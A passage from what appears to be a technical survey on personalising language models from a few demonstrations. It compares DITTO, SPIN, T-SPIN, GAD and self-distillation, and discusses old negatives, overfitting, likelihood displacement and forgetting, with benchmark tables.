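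Developers of game-playing agents use looser versions of this idea. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), an agent trains against a stored copy of itself, which stays fixed for a whole episode so that the opponent doesn't change with every update. The sampling favours recent copies, and one setting controls how strongly. Favouring them more keeps the opponents challenging but makes them less varied.

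For demonstrations, whether the history helps depends on the reference model. The following table continues the running example with exact rounds and $\beta=1$, starting from a model that writes informally 20% of the time:

| Reference | Negatives from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Newest model | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Frozen | All past models equally | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
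| Replaced every round | Newest model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Replaced every round | All past models equally | 80% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

With a frozen reference, keeping earlier samples as negatives stops the model from oscillating endlessly, and it settles at the compromise between user and reference given by the convergence formula. If the reference moves, keeping those samples makes the model overshoot. The initial model's tidy emails stay among the negatives long after the model has stopped writing them, so each round pushes it further towards informality.

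Fictitious play guarantees only that the average over all the models converges, but the user gets the latest model. If each round were solved exactly against the full history at DITTO's $\beta$ of 0.05, the share of informal emails would be nearly 100% for three rounds, drop to 21% in the fourth and return to nearly 100% in the fifth, even though the average would stay fairly close to the user's 80%. DITTO avoids such jumps by taking small steps.

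Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tested how many past models SPIN should draw its negatives from. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on UltraChat for three rounds. They also added a weak KL penalty towards the original model, which is equivalent to using a weighted geometric average of the newest model (95%) and the original (5%) as the reference. These are the average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard:

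| Negatives from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Two newest models equally | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

The mixture finished 0.9 points ahead, and more than half of that lead came from the mathematics test. Chance may explain some of the lead, because the two versions' mathematics scores already differed by 1.1 points in round 1, when both sampled only from the original model and should have been identical.

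The mixture may have done better because the version with only new negatives moved too little in each round. That version hardly improved in three rounds, so it was probably nowhere near overshooting, and the additional push from old negatives can help such a model. The mixture's lead therefore need not contradict the calculation above, in which old negatives are harmful when the reference moves.

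Alami and colleagues also tried full fictitious play, which gives equal weight to all the models trained so far. The original model drops out of this average after the first round, so it includes more than two models only from the fourth round on. They report slightly better writing and slightly worse reasoning on MT-Bench with the KL penalty, and clearer gains in writing and role-play without it. They call the results promising, but a few rounds are a very short test of a method that depends on a long history.

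They also noticed the mismatch between SPIN's negatives and its reference, and tried to remove it by sampling the negatives from the geometric average itself. This is hard because a language model writes one token at a time, and the average of two models over whole replies doesn't split into averages over tokens. They trained a separate sampler to approximate it, and performance fell from the second round on. They attribute this to the sampler's settings, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether matching the negatives to the reference would help.

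*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) also limits how old the negatives can be. It trains each new model against samples from up to three of the latest models, so by the fourth round it no longer uses the initial model's samples.

### A pool of recent samples

Ma and colleagues tested reusing old negatives in GAD, where the discriminator is a separate network. They stored the latest 4,096 comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from them. The batches stayed the same size, so the old comparisons replaced new ones and the discriminator needed no extra training. The student still learned only from its newest replies.

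Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three random seeds each, and had three language models judge the answers on four sets of prompts. The pool raised GAD's average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. For the Qwen student, the pool's gain over ordinary GAD was larger than GAD's gain over SFT according to two of the three judges. GAD scored higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, although Ma and colleagues caution that these aren't independent tests, because the combinations share prompts and reference answers.

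The discriminator was also steadier with the pool. In the single pair of runs behind the earlier count, its accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it, and the pool raised its lowest accuracy from 41% to 46%. The two students were writing different replies by then, so these figures depend on both the student and the discriminator.

The running example shows how a pool changes the reward. While the model writes informally 20% of the time, new negatives alone give a reward gap of 2.77. Suppose recent models wrote informally half the time. If half the negatives come from the pool, 35% of them are informal, and the gap becomes

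$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65}=\log 7.43\approx2.01.$$

If the model's drop to 20% was temporary, the smaller gap prevents an overreaction. But if the model has permanently moved from 50% to the user's 80%, new negatives would give a gap of zero, while the same pool keeps the gap at 0.77 and pushes the model past 80%.

Ma and colleagues state when the benefit outweighs the harm. Let $V_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{pool}}$ be the variances of the learned reward, which measure how much it would differ between repeated runs, and let $B$ be the systematic error that the old samples introduce. If training on new negatives has no systematic error, the pool gives a more accurate reward when

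$$B^2<V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{pool}}.$$

In the example, the pool shifts the reward gap by 0.77, so $B^2$ for the gap is about 0.59. The variance from estimating the model's 20% share with $n$ new samples is roughly $1/(0.16\,n)$, which falls below 0.59 once $n$ reaches about 11. Beyond that, even a pool that removed all of this variance would add more error than it removed. DITTO draws ten samples per prompt, which is close to this threshold. But real emails vary in far more than two ways, so their variance is larger and old samples can still help at larger $n$.

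The condition is a theorem about assumed quantities, and the experiments don't measure $B$ or either variance. $B$ was probably small because the pool held only comparisons from the last 16 steps of a 748-step run, and the student can't have changed much in 16 steps. SPIN's old negatives, by contrast, come from a model that is a whole round, or thousands of gradient steps, out of date.

Old comparisons also prevent the discriminator from forgetting. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from false answers to unhelpful refusals. The new negatives would then all be refusals, and the discriminator might stop scoring false answers low, even though the student could return to them. If half the negatives are old, the average loss on the old comparisons can be at most twice the total loss, so the discriminator can't reach a low total loss while doing badly on them.

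DITTO and SPIN might not benefit in the same way. In GAD, an old sample directly affects only the discriminator, and the student learns from its scores on new replies. In DITTO and SPIN, one network serves as both reward and policy, so training on an old sample directly changes what the model writes.

### Ranking new samples above the initial model's

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, uses the initial model's samples throughout training. For each prompt it ranks the demonstration $y$ above a new sample $y'$, and ranks $y'$ above a sample $y_0$ from the initial model. With the logistic loss $\ell$, it minimises

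$$\mathbb E\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)}\right)+w\,\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y_0\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The experiments used $\beta=1$. The weight $w$ was zero in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ came from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards.

The second term is an inter-checkpoint comparison. It compares samples from the newest model with samples from the oldest, the pair most likely to be ranked correctly. In one published example, the prompt asked for a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped the community in a crisis. The initial model replied with a list of ten questions about the organisation. After three rounds of training, the model wrote a proper letter.

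One of the two reasons *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives for the design is that the comparison with the initial model remains informative after the comparison between demonstrations and new samples has stopped being informative. This reason relies on the same mistaken claim about SPIN's loss as the argument for SPACE.

The other reason is that SPIN's implicit reward is relative to a reference model, which is the model from the previous round. The reward measures how much a reply's probability has changed since that round, not how probable the reply is now. In nearly half the pairs in SPIN's second round, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability. T-SPIN removes the reference model from the loss, so the reply with the higher reward is always the more probable one.

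But a demonstration being less probable than a sample doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed. If the model matched the user perfectly, both would come from the same distribution, and each would be the less probable one equally often.

Dropping the reference also changes the target. The derivation of T-SPIN replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out distributions. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all possible replies. In the running example, a model that already wrote informally 80% of the time would fall to 58% after an exact round of T-SPIN. The problem would be worse for real emails, since nearly all possible 300-token sequences are gibberish. T-SPIN must therefore depend on finite data and early stopping even more than SPIN does.

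In practice it worked better than SPIN. The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and five rounds, and these are the average scores on ten benchmarks:

| | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 42.51 |
| SFT on 200,000 demonstrations | 42.01 | 44.17 |
| SPIN, best round | 41.14 | 42.60 |
| SPIN, round 5 | 40.62 | 42.32 |
| T-SPIN without the initial model's samples, round 5 | 41.79 | – |
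| T-SPIN, round 5 | 43.47 | 45.02 |

T-SPIN improved in every round on both models and finished above SFT with a quarter of the demonstrations. The comparisons with the initial model account for 1.7 points of its score in the first column. Even without them, T-SPIN finished above SPIN, so removing the reference probably helped too.

Two of the ten benchmarks account for nearly 90% of the improvement in the first column. The school mathematics score rose from 25.9 to 40.7, and the instruction-following score from 2.8 to 31.1. A starting score of 2.8 is surprisingly low for a model that had already had SFT. More SFT on the same dataset also raised each score by about 16 points, whereas in SPIN's original experiments it had lowered this model's average. Some of these gains may therefore come from the model learning the experiments' prompt format, which could happen with any of the methods.

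### What the negatives cost

Sampling from the current model adds the most time in DITTO, where it is the main reason that training takes longer than SFT. On large datasets, sampling takes a smaller share of training time. In SPACE, generating one reply per prompt took about a fifth of each round. New samples are least reliable late in training, when they differ from the demonstrations mostly by chance.

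Samples from earlier checkpoints don't need to be generated again, but they can still add training time. SPIN adds them to the new samples, which doubles the number of gradient steps per round. The older samples are most misleading when the model is improving quickly and the reference model is updated along with it.

The initial model has to generate its samples only once, and T-SPIN saves memory by not keeping a reference model. These samples are useful early on, while the model still opens every email with "I hope this email finds you well." They can't correct an excess that develops during training. If the model starts to put three slang words in every sentence, ranking the initial model's samples below the user's emails only encourages more slang, because those samples contain none. To correct the excess, training needs negatives that contain it, and those can only come from the current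 model or a recent checkpoint.

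## Overfitting to a handful of demonstrations

DITTO can use as many losing emails as the model generates, but it relies on the user for the winning ones. In a typical run, it compares 280 samples with the same seven emails, and each email wins about 120 comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that DITTO beats SFT partly because it uses far more data. The extra data consists of comparisons with the model's own samples, which add no information about the user. Two people who wrote the same seven emails would give DITTO the same data to learn from, even if the rest of their writing was very different.

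Comparisons between checkpoints are a partial exception, because their winners are model samples. But these samples are good examples only if the model has been improving.

With so few demonstrations, training can fail in three ways. The model may repeat the seven emails verbatim. It may learn accidental features that distinguish the emails from the samples, such as length, names or topics. Or it may lose abilities that writing the emails doesn't require, such as writing code. Each failure can occur without the others, so each needs its own test.

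### Reciting the emails

The convergence formulas treated $p_E$ as everything the user might write. In the benchmark data, each prompt has a single reply $y^*$, so the observed $p_E$ gives that reply a probability of 1 and every other reply 0. The DPO loss for the prompt is then

$$\sum_{y'} q(y'\mid x)\,\log\Big(1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y^*)-\hat r(x,y'))}\Big).$$

Every reply except $y^*$ appears only as a loser, so moving probability from any of them to $y^*$ always lowers the loss. In the running example, the user writes informally 80% of the time, but suppose the one email for a prompt is informal. Training would then settle at 100% informal for that prompt instead of 77.8%. With real emails, the model would end up always producing the exact text of the demonstration.

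The frozen reference doesn't prevent overfitting in the limit. The resting point multiplies a power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a power of $p_E$, so any reply with $p_E=0$ ends up with probability zero for every $\beta$.

If the model recited an email, its new samples would equal the demonstration, and pairing the two would give no gradient. The replay comparisons would still train the model toward the email, because they rank it above older, different samples. The inter-checkpoint comparisons and the second term in T-SPIN's loss would do the same, because the newest sample would be a copy of the email. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* presents that second term as a source of stability, but with seven demonstrations it could reinforce recitation.

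DITTO also has no way to label a sample as equally good as the demonstration. It ranks the sample lower unless the two match word for word. Cai and colleagues allow ties in RARO for a related reason. When their critic evaluated single answers, it did no better than chance once the policy matched the expert, and its rewards became too noisy to learn from. A tie label might help DITTO too, but it would require a way to decide which samples count as ties.

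Reciting the seven emails on their own prompts would not in itself hurt the user, who wants emails for new prompts. The loss has no term for new prompts, so a model that recites the seven emails and writes generic ones everywhere else would have the same loss as a model that recites them and uses the user's style everywhere else. Which model training produces depends on how the network generalises.

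DITTO's results on new prompts show that it learned more than the seven texts, but one of the published outputs is a borderline case. One participant's demonstration asked a faculty member which of several colleagues would be taking students that summer. For a new prompt about undergraduate research positions, the DITTO model wrote to an organisation and asked which of its summer programmes were still accepting applications. The wording is new, but the central question is nearly the same. Because that question suits both prompts, we can't tell whether the model learned how this person asks for help or just reused the request.

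### How far training stops from that limit

Shaikh and colleagues stop the initial SFT when the training loss on a batch approaches 1.00. If that loss is an average per token, the model at that point gives a 300-token training email a probability of about $e^{-300}$, or one in $10^{130}$. To reproduce the email word for word half the time, the model would have to raise its log-probability by about 299.

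The DPO gradient becomes small long before that. If the reference is the model after SFT, a rise of 299 in the email's log-probability gives it an implicit reward of about 15 at $\beta=0.05$. Against a sample with a reward of zero, the pair's weight in the gradient would be about three in ten million. A rise of 0.2 per token is enough to reduce the weight to 0.05. The weight shrinks less with new samples, because the current model has usually made them more probable too, which narrows the gap in reward.

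The short training run and low learning rate limit overfitting even more. SFT uses a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, while preference training uses $10^{-6}$ and warms up over the first ten of its 40 steps. The optimiser, AdamW, usually changes each trained weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The 40 steps together can therefore move a weight by roughly $3.5\times10^{-5}$, little more than a single SFT step at its peak. Word-for-word recitation therefore seems unlikely unless SFT has already caused it.

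### Learning the wrong difference

Accidental features are harder to rule out. Suppose half of the user's emails mention a day of the week. The chance that all of seven emails will mention one, or that none will, is 1 in 64. If emails have 200 independent features like this, about three will look like fixed habits of the user. With 20 emails, the chance for each feature falls to about 1 in 500,000. Extra model samples can't replace the missing emails, because they only show how the model's writing varies.

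In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) warn of a similar problem in training models to reason. If all expert solutions count as good and all model solutions as bad, the reward may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of sound reasoning. They therefore label a model's solution good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad otherwise, and they add expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples.

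Their method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when they chose the best of three reward versions for each combination. On school mathematics with a 7B Qwen model, the version that scored only the end of a solution reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for SFT and 38.4% for the version that scored every token. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the choice of labels contributed.

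DITTO users care a lot about style, so a reward that recognises it partly measures what it should. But ranking demonstrations above other texts could also teach the reward to tell substance from style. For example, training could rank a demonstration above a copy that has the same slang and punctuation but gives the wrong meeting time, so that only the error distinguishes the two.

The robotics benchmark *KlaskTron-IL*, based on a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with a peg, offers a simple example of what may be an accidental feature. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports that a GAIL discriminator learned a useful feature, since its score for a move fell steadily as the peg got further from the ball. But the expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second and the learner's ranged up to 1.0, so the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone. This is only a possible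 explanation for the learner's poor play, because the discriminator was right just 55–60% of the time and can't have made full use of such an obvious difference.

A discriminator can also separate the two sides too well. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes discriminators that learn early in training to distinguish a fixed expert dataset perfectly from the learner's behaviour. They then give all the learner's attempts a score of zero, so the scores don't show which attempts are better. Perfect separation has a milder effect in DITTO, where the weights on the separated pairs shrink and the model stops learning from them.

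*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) finds that a discriminator's early training can be unstable, depending on the number and distribution of demonstrations. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial methods often copy a teacher's behaviour in situations where it doesn't fit, and that having few examples worsens this.

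Yet adversarial imitation also has a reputation for working well with few demonstrations, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, and GAIL's results support it. The reputation comes mostly from control tasks, where one recording can contain hundreds of situations and actions. Memorizing the recorded actions may also not be enough in a simulator, because repeating them from a slightly different start can soon fail. Email prompts have neither advantage, since each comes with only one complete text, and nothing goes wrong when the model repeats it.

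### When the demonstration becomes less probable

In preference training, the same comparisons can lead a model either to memorise the demonstrations or to make them less probable. The second outcome, called likelihood displacement, happened in a round of SPIN.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why. The DPO derivation starts from a penalty for departing from the reference on every possible reply. They prove that a much weaker penalty, which covers only the set $S_x$ of replies in the dataset, leads to exactly the same loss:

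$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Replies outside $S_x$ are free under this objective. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among them. At the optimum, moving a little probability from a reply in the dataset to the best one outside it must not change the objective, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}-1\right).$$

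If some unseen reply is at least as good as the demonstration, the demonstration's probability falls to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value. For example, with $\beta=0.5$, a demonstration worth 1, a sample worth 0 and an unseen email worth 1, the demonstration's probability falls to 37% of its reference value and the sample's to 5%. Their implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1, so the loss is the same as for a solution with that difference in which the demonstration becomes more probable.

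The condition probably holds for most emails, because a user could usually have written another one just as good. The result also shows that the frozen reference offers little protection. DITTO's loss compares the model with its reference only on the seven demonstrations and the samples for the same seven prompts, so it doesn't measure how far the model has moved on a new email, let alone on a programming problem.

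Pipano and colleagues propose a loss called SquaredPO, which replaces the KL penalty, changing the implicit reward to $\beta\log t/t$, where $t=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In their tests on Reddit summaries, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. It would also discourage memorisation, because this reward peaks at $t=e$ and then falls. But for a 300-token email, the reward peaks when each token's probability has risen by just 0.3%. SquaredPO might therefore work better for demonstrations that are already fairly probable than for a style that the model rarely produces.

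Other research connects displacement with pairs whose two replies are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier study that measured this similarity inside the model. In that study, removing the pairs with the most similar replies could reduce displacement more than adding an SFT term to the loss. DITTO's later samples should resemble the demonstrations more than its early ones do, so displacement could become more likely as training succeeds. Filtering out similar pairs would then remove the samples closest to what the user wants.

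*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred reply and of others with a similar meaning, but barely affected unrelated replies. With many pairs, these effects interfered with each other, which may be why some preferred replies became less probable. DITTO treats a sample as a negative even when it imitates the user well, and making that sample less probable for one prompt could also make the user's emails for the other six less probable. But training needs updates to spread between replies to some extent, because otherwise the model couldn't learn to write new emails that sound like the user.

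Shaikh and colleagues don't report the probability of the demonstrations during training. Without it, we can't tell whether DITTO moves towards memorisation or displacement.

### Rounds, number of emails and similarity

Shaikh and colleagues attribute the decline after more than six rounds to overfitting. But a seventh round adds both ten gradient steps and new samples, so the experiment doesn't show which of these causes the decline.

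They also varied the number of demonstrations. Compared with training on one text, the win rate was 5% higher with two, 11.9% higher with three and 15.4% higher with seven. These are relative improvements, averaged over authors. The third text added almost seven points, and the next four together added three and a half.

If the full method's 70% win rate corresponds to seven texts, one text gave about 61%. That is surprisingly high if training with a single text always ranked above every sample causes severe overfitting. The judge scored outputs for new prompts, so even one demonstration must have taught the model something that generalized. The levelling off may mean that three texts reveal most of an author's style, or that 40 steps are too few to learn much more from the other four.

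The similarity of the texts might also matter. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate the cohesiveness of each author's demonstrations from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. The correlation was 0.42, which they call moderate. If each author contributed one data point, this result could easily be chance, because a correlation would need to exceed 0.63 with ten authors, or 0.44 with twenty, to be significant at the 5% level.

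They suggest sorting a user's writing into styles and training a separate model on each. This would give each model a more consistent target but fewer texts to learn from. Similar texts also share more accidental features, such as their topic.

### Forgetting how to write code

The clearest evidence of damage comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems on which Shaikh and colleagues tested the DITTO model for one randomly chosen student. The original Mistral model solved 31% of the problems on its first attempt, while the DITTO model solved 13%. DITTO models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

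The refusals suggest that the model may have kept its coding knowledge and might be answering as the student would. Either way, the user gets no program. Shaikh and colleagues tested only one author and give no score for the model after SFT alone. The SFT stage may have caused most of the damage, since its learning rate is much higher.

DITTO trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, so switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. Shaikh and colleagues gave the original model the demonstrations and each coding problem, and prompted it to choose between the specialised model and the general one. With this routing, the coding score returned to 31%.

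This remedy works around the forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The test covered only coding problems, so a router that always chose the general model would have scored just as well. Users would need the router to recognise emails too. Some requests also need both models, such as an email in the user's style that explains a piece of code.

General ability also matters for emails. Shaikh and colleagues found that the version of Mistral without instruction training won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO after SFT, and 9.4% with few-shot prompting. They conclude that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like the user. DITTO relies on abilities the model already has, some of which DITTO's training could damage.

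### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Shaikh and colleagues added the replay and inter-checkpoint comparisons to counter overfitting. The ablation is consistent with that purpose, since removing either kind lowered win rates (only slightly for the inter-checkpoint comparisons), but it doesn't measure memorisation. Replay could instead help by adding more varied negatives or by keeping old behaviour from returning. Cai and colleagues store past answers for a similar reason, to keep their critic from forgetting.

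| Safeguard | Where it acts | Evidence in the DITTO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference with $\beta=0.05$ | Objective | Win rate when the reference moves |
| New samples every ten steps | Objective | Win rate without them |
| Replay comparisons | Objective | Win rate without them |
| Inter-checkpoint comparisons | Objective | Win rate without them |
| Stopping SFT early | Training budget | None |
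| 40 gradient steps | Training budget | Win rate with more rounds, which also add samples |
| Learning rate of $10^{-6}$ | Training budget | Tuned on one author per collection, with no separate results |
| Low-rank adapter | Training budget | No significant difference from full fine-tuning for a few authors |

The limits on the training budget probably do the most to prevent recitation, but there is the least evidence for their effect. The comparison with full fine-tuning suggests that the adapter's small size isn't essential for good win rates, but it doesn't measure forgetting.

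The researchers could have tested for memorisation directly without new data, because they had five held-out texts from each author. They could have measured how much training raised the log-probability of the seven training texts and of the five held-out ones. If only the seven had become more probable, the model would be memorising. They could also have counted long phrases that new outputs share with the demonstrations, and repeated both tests without replay.

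### Learning from demonstrations without negatives

A model can also train on its own samples without treating them as losers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's input contains the prompt, a demonstration for that prompt, and an instruction to write its own response, while the student's input contains only the prompt. The student writes a reply, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

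The corresponding objective is to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y^*)\big),$$

although the reverse order of the two distributions worked better in practice. The important difference from DITTO is the target. In DITTO, one reply per prompt makes a single text the ideal output. In SDFT, the target is everything the teacher might write after reading the demonstration, so the student learns to recite only if the teacher does.

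The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on three tasks and tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities, where it had averaged 65.5 before training:

| Training task | New task, SFT | New task, SDFT | Other abilities, SFT | Other abilities, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

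SDFT learned each task better than SFT did and lost at most one point elsewhere. On HumanEval, one of the six benchmarks, SFT lowered the score from 65.8 to between 50.0 and 62.1, while SDFT raised it slightly. Then training the SFT models on general prompts, with the original model as teacher, brought their averages back up to between 60.2 and 63.7.

SDFT also did better on a test closer to memorisation. The researchers trained models on questions about natural disasters in 2025, then asked indirect questions that needed the same facts. The model trained with SFT answered 80% correctly, and the one trained with SDFT answered 98%. The SFT model had learned many of the answers but couldn't use them as flexibly.

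Part of the advantage comes from training on the model's own samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its original distribution on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the paper's language-model experiments and 96% in a small image task. The paper then compared four kinds of training, which differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they used negative examples. The two methods that used the model's own samples caused less forgetting, with or without negatives. SimPO, which learns from negatives in a fixed dataset, behaved much like SFT.

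The methods that forgot little raise the probability of text the model already writes. DITTO also trains on its own samples, but in about 90% of its comparisons the sample is the rejected text and the user's demonstration is the preferred one. We therefore can't assume that DITTO forgets less than SFT just because it samples during training, and its HumanEval score is no evidence that it forgets less.

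The samples also have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting when SFT used only samples from the initial model, and less when it used samples collected throughout a reinforcement learning run. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that SFT on a self-teacher's outputs caused more forgetting than training the student on its own attempts.

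None of this shows that SDFT would work with seven emails. Its medical task had about 20,000 training examples. SDFT also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. A 3B model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7B model did four points better and a 14B model seven points better. For DITTO's Mistral 7B, the teacher would be roughly the few-shot model that did worse than SFT in the benchmark. SDFT was also weak at making fundamental changes to how a model writes, and an unusual personal style might require such a change.

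SDFT can also pass on accidental features of the teacher's writing. Some students copied the teacher's opening, "Based on the text...", although they had been given no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed these openings.

More information about the user would address the problem more directly than any change to the loss. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies self-distillation to the messages users send after a reply. The teacher sees the follow-up, such as a complaint that an email is too formal, and the student learns to write what the teacher would have written with that information. Unlike ten more samples, each follow-up gives the model information about the user that may be missing from the seven emails.
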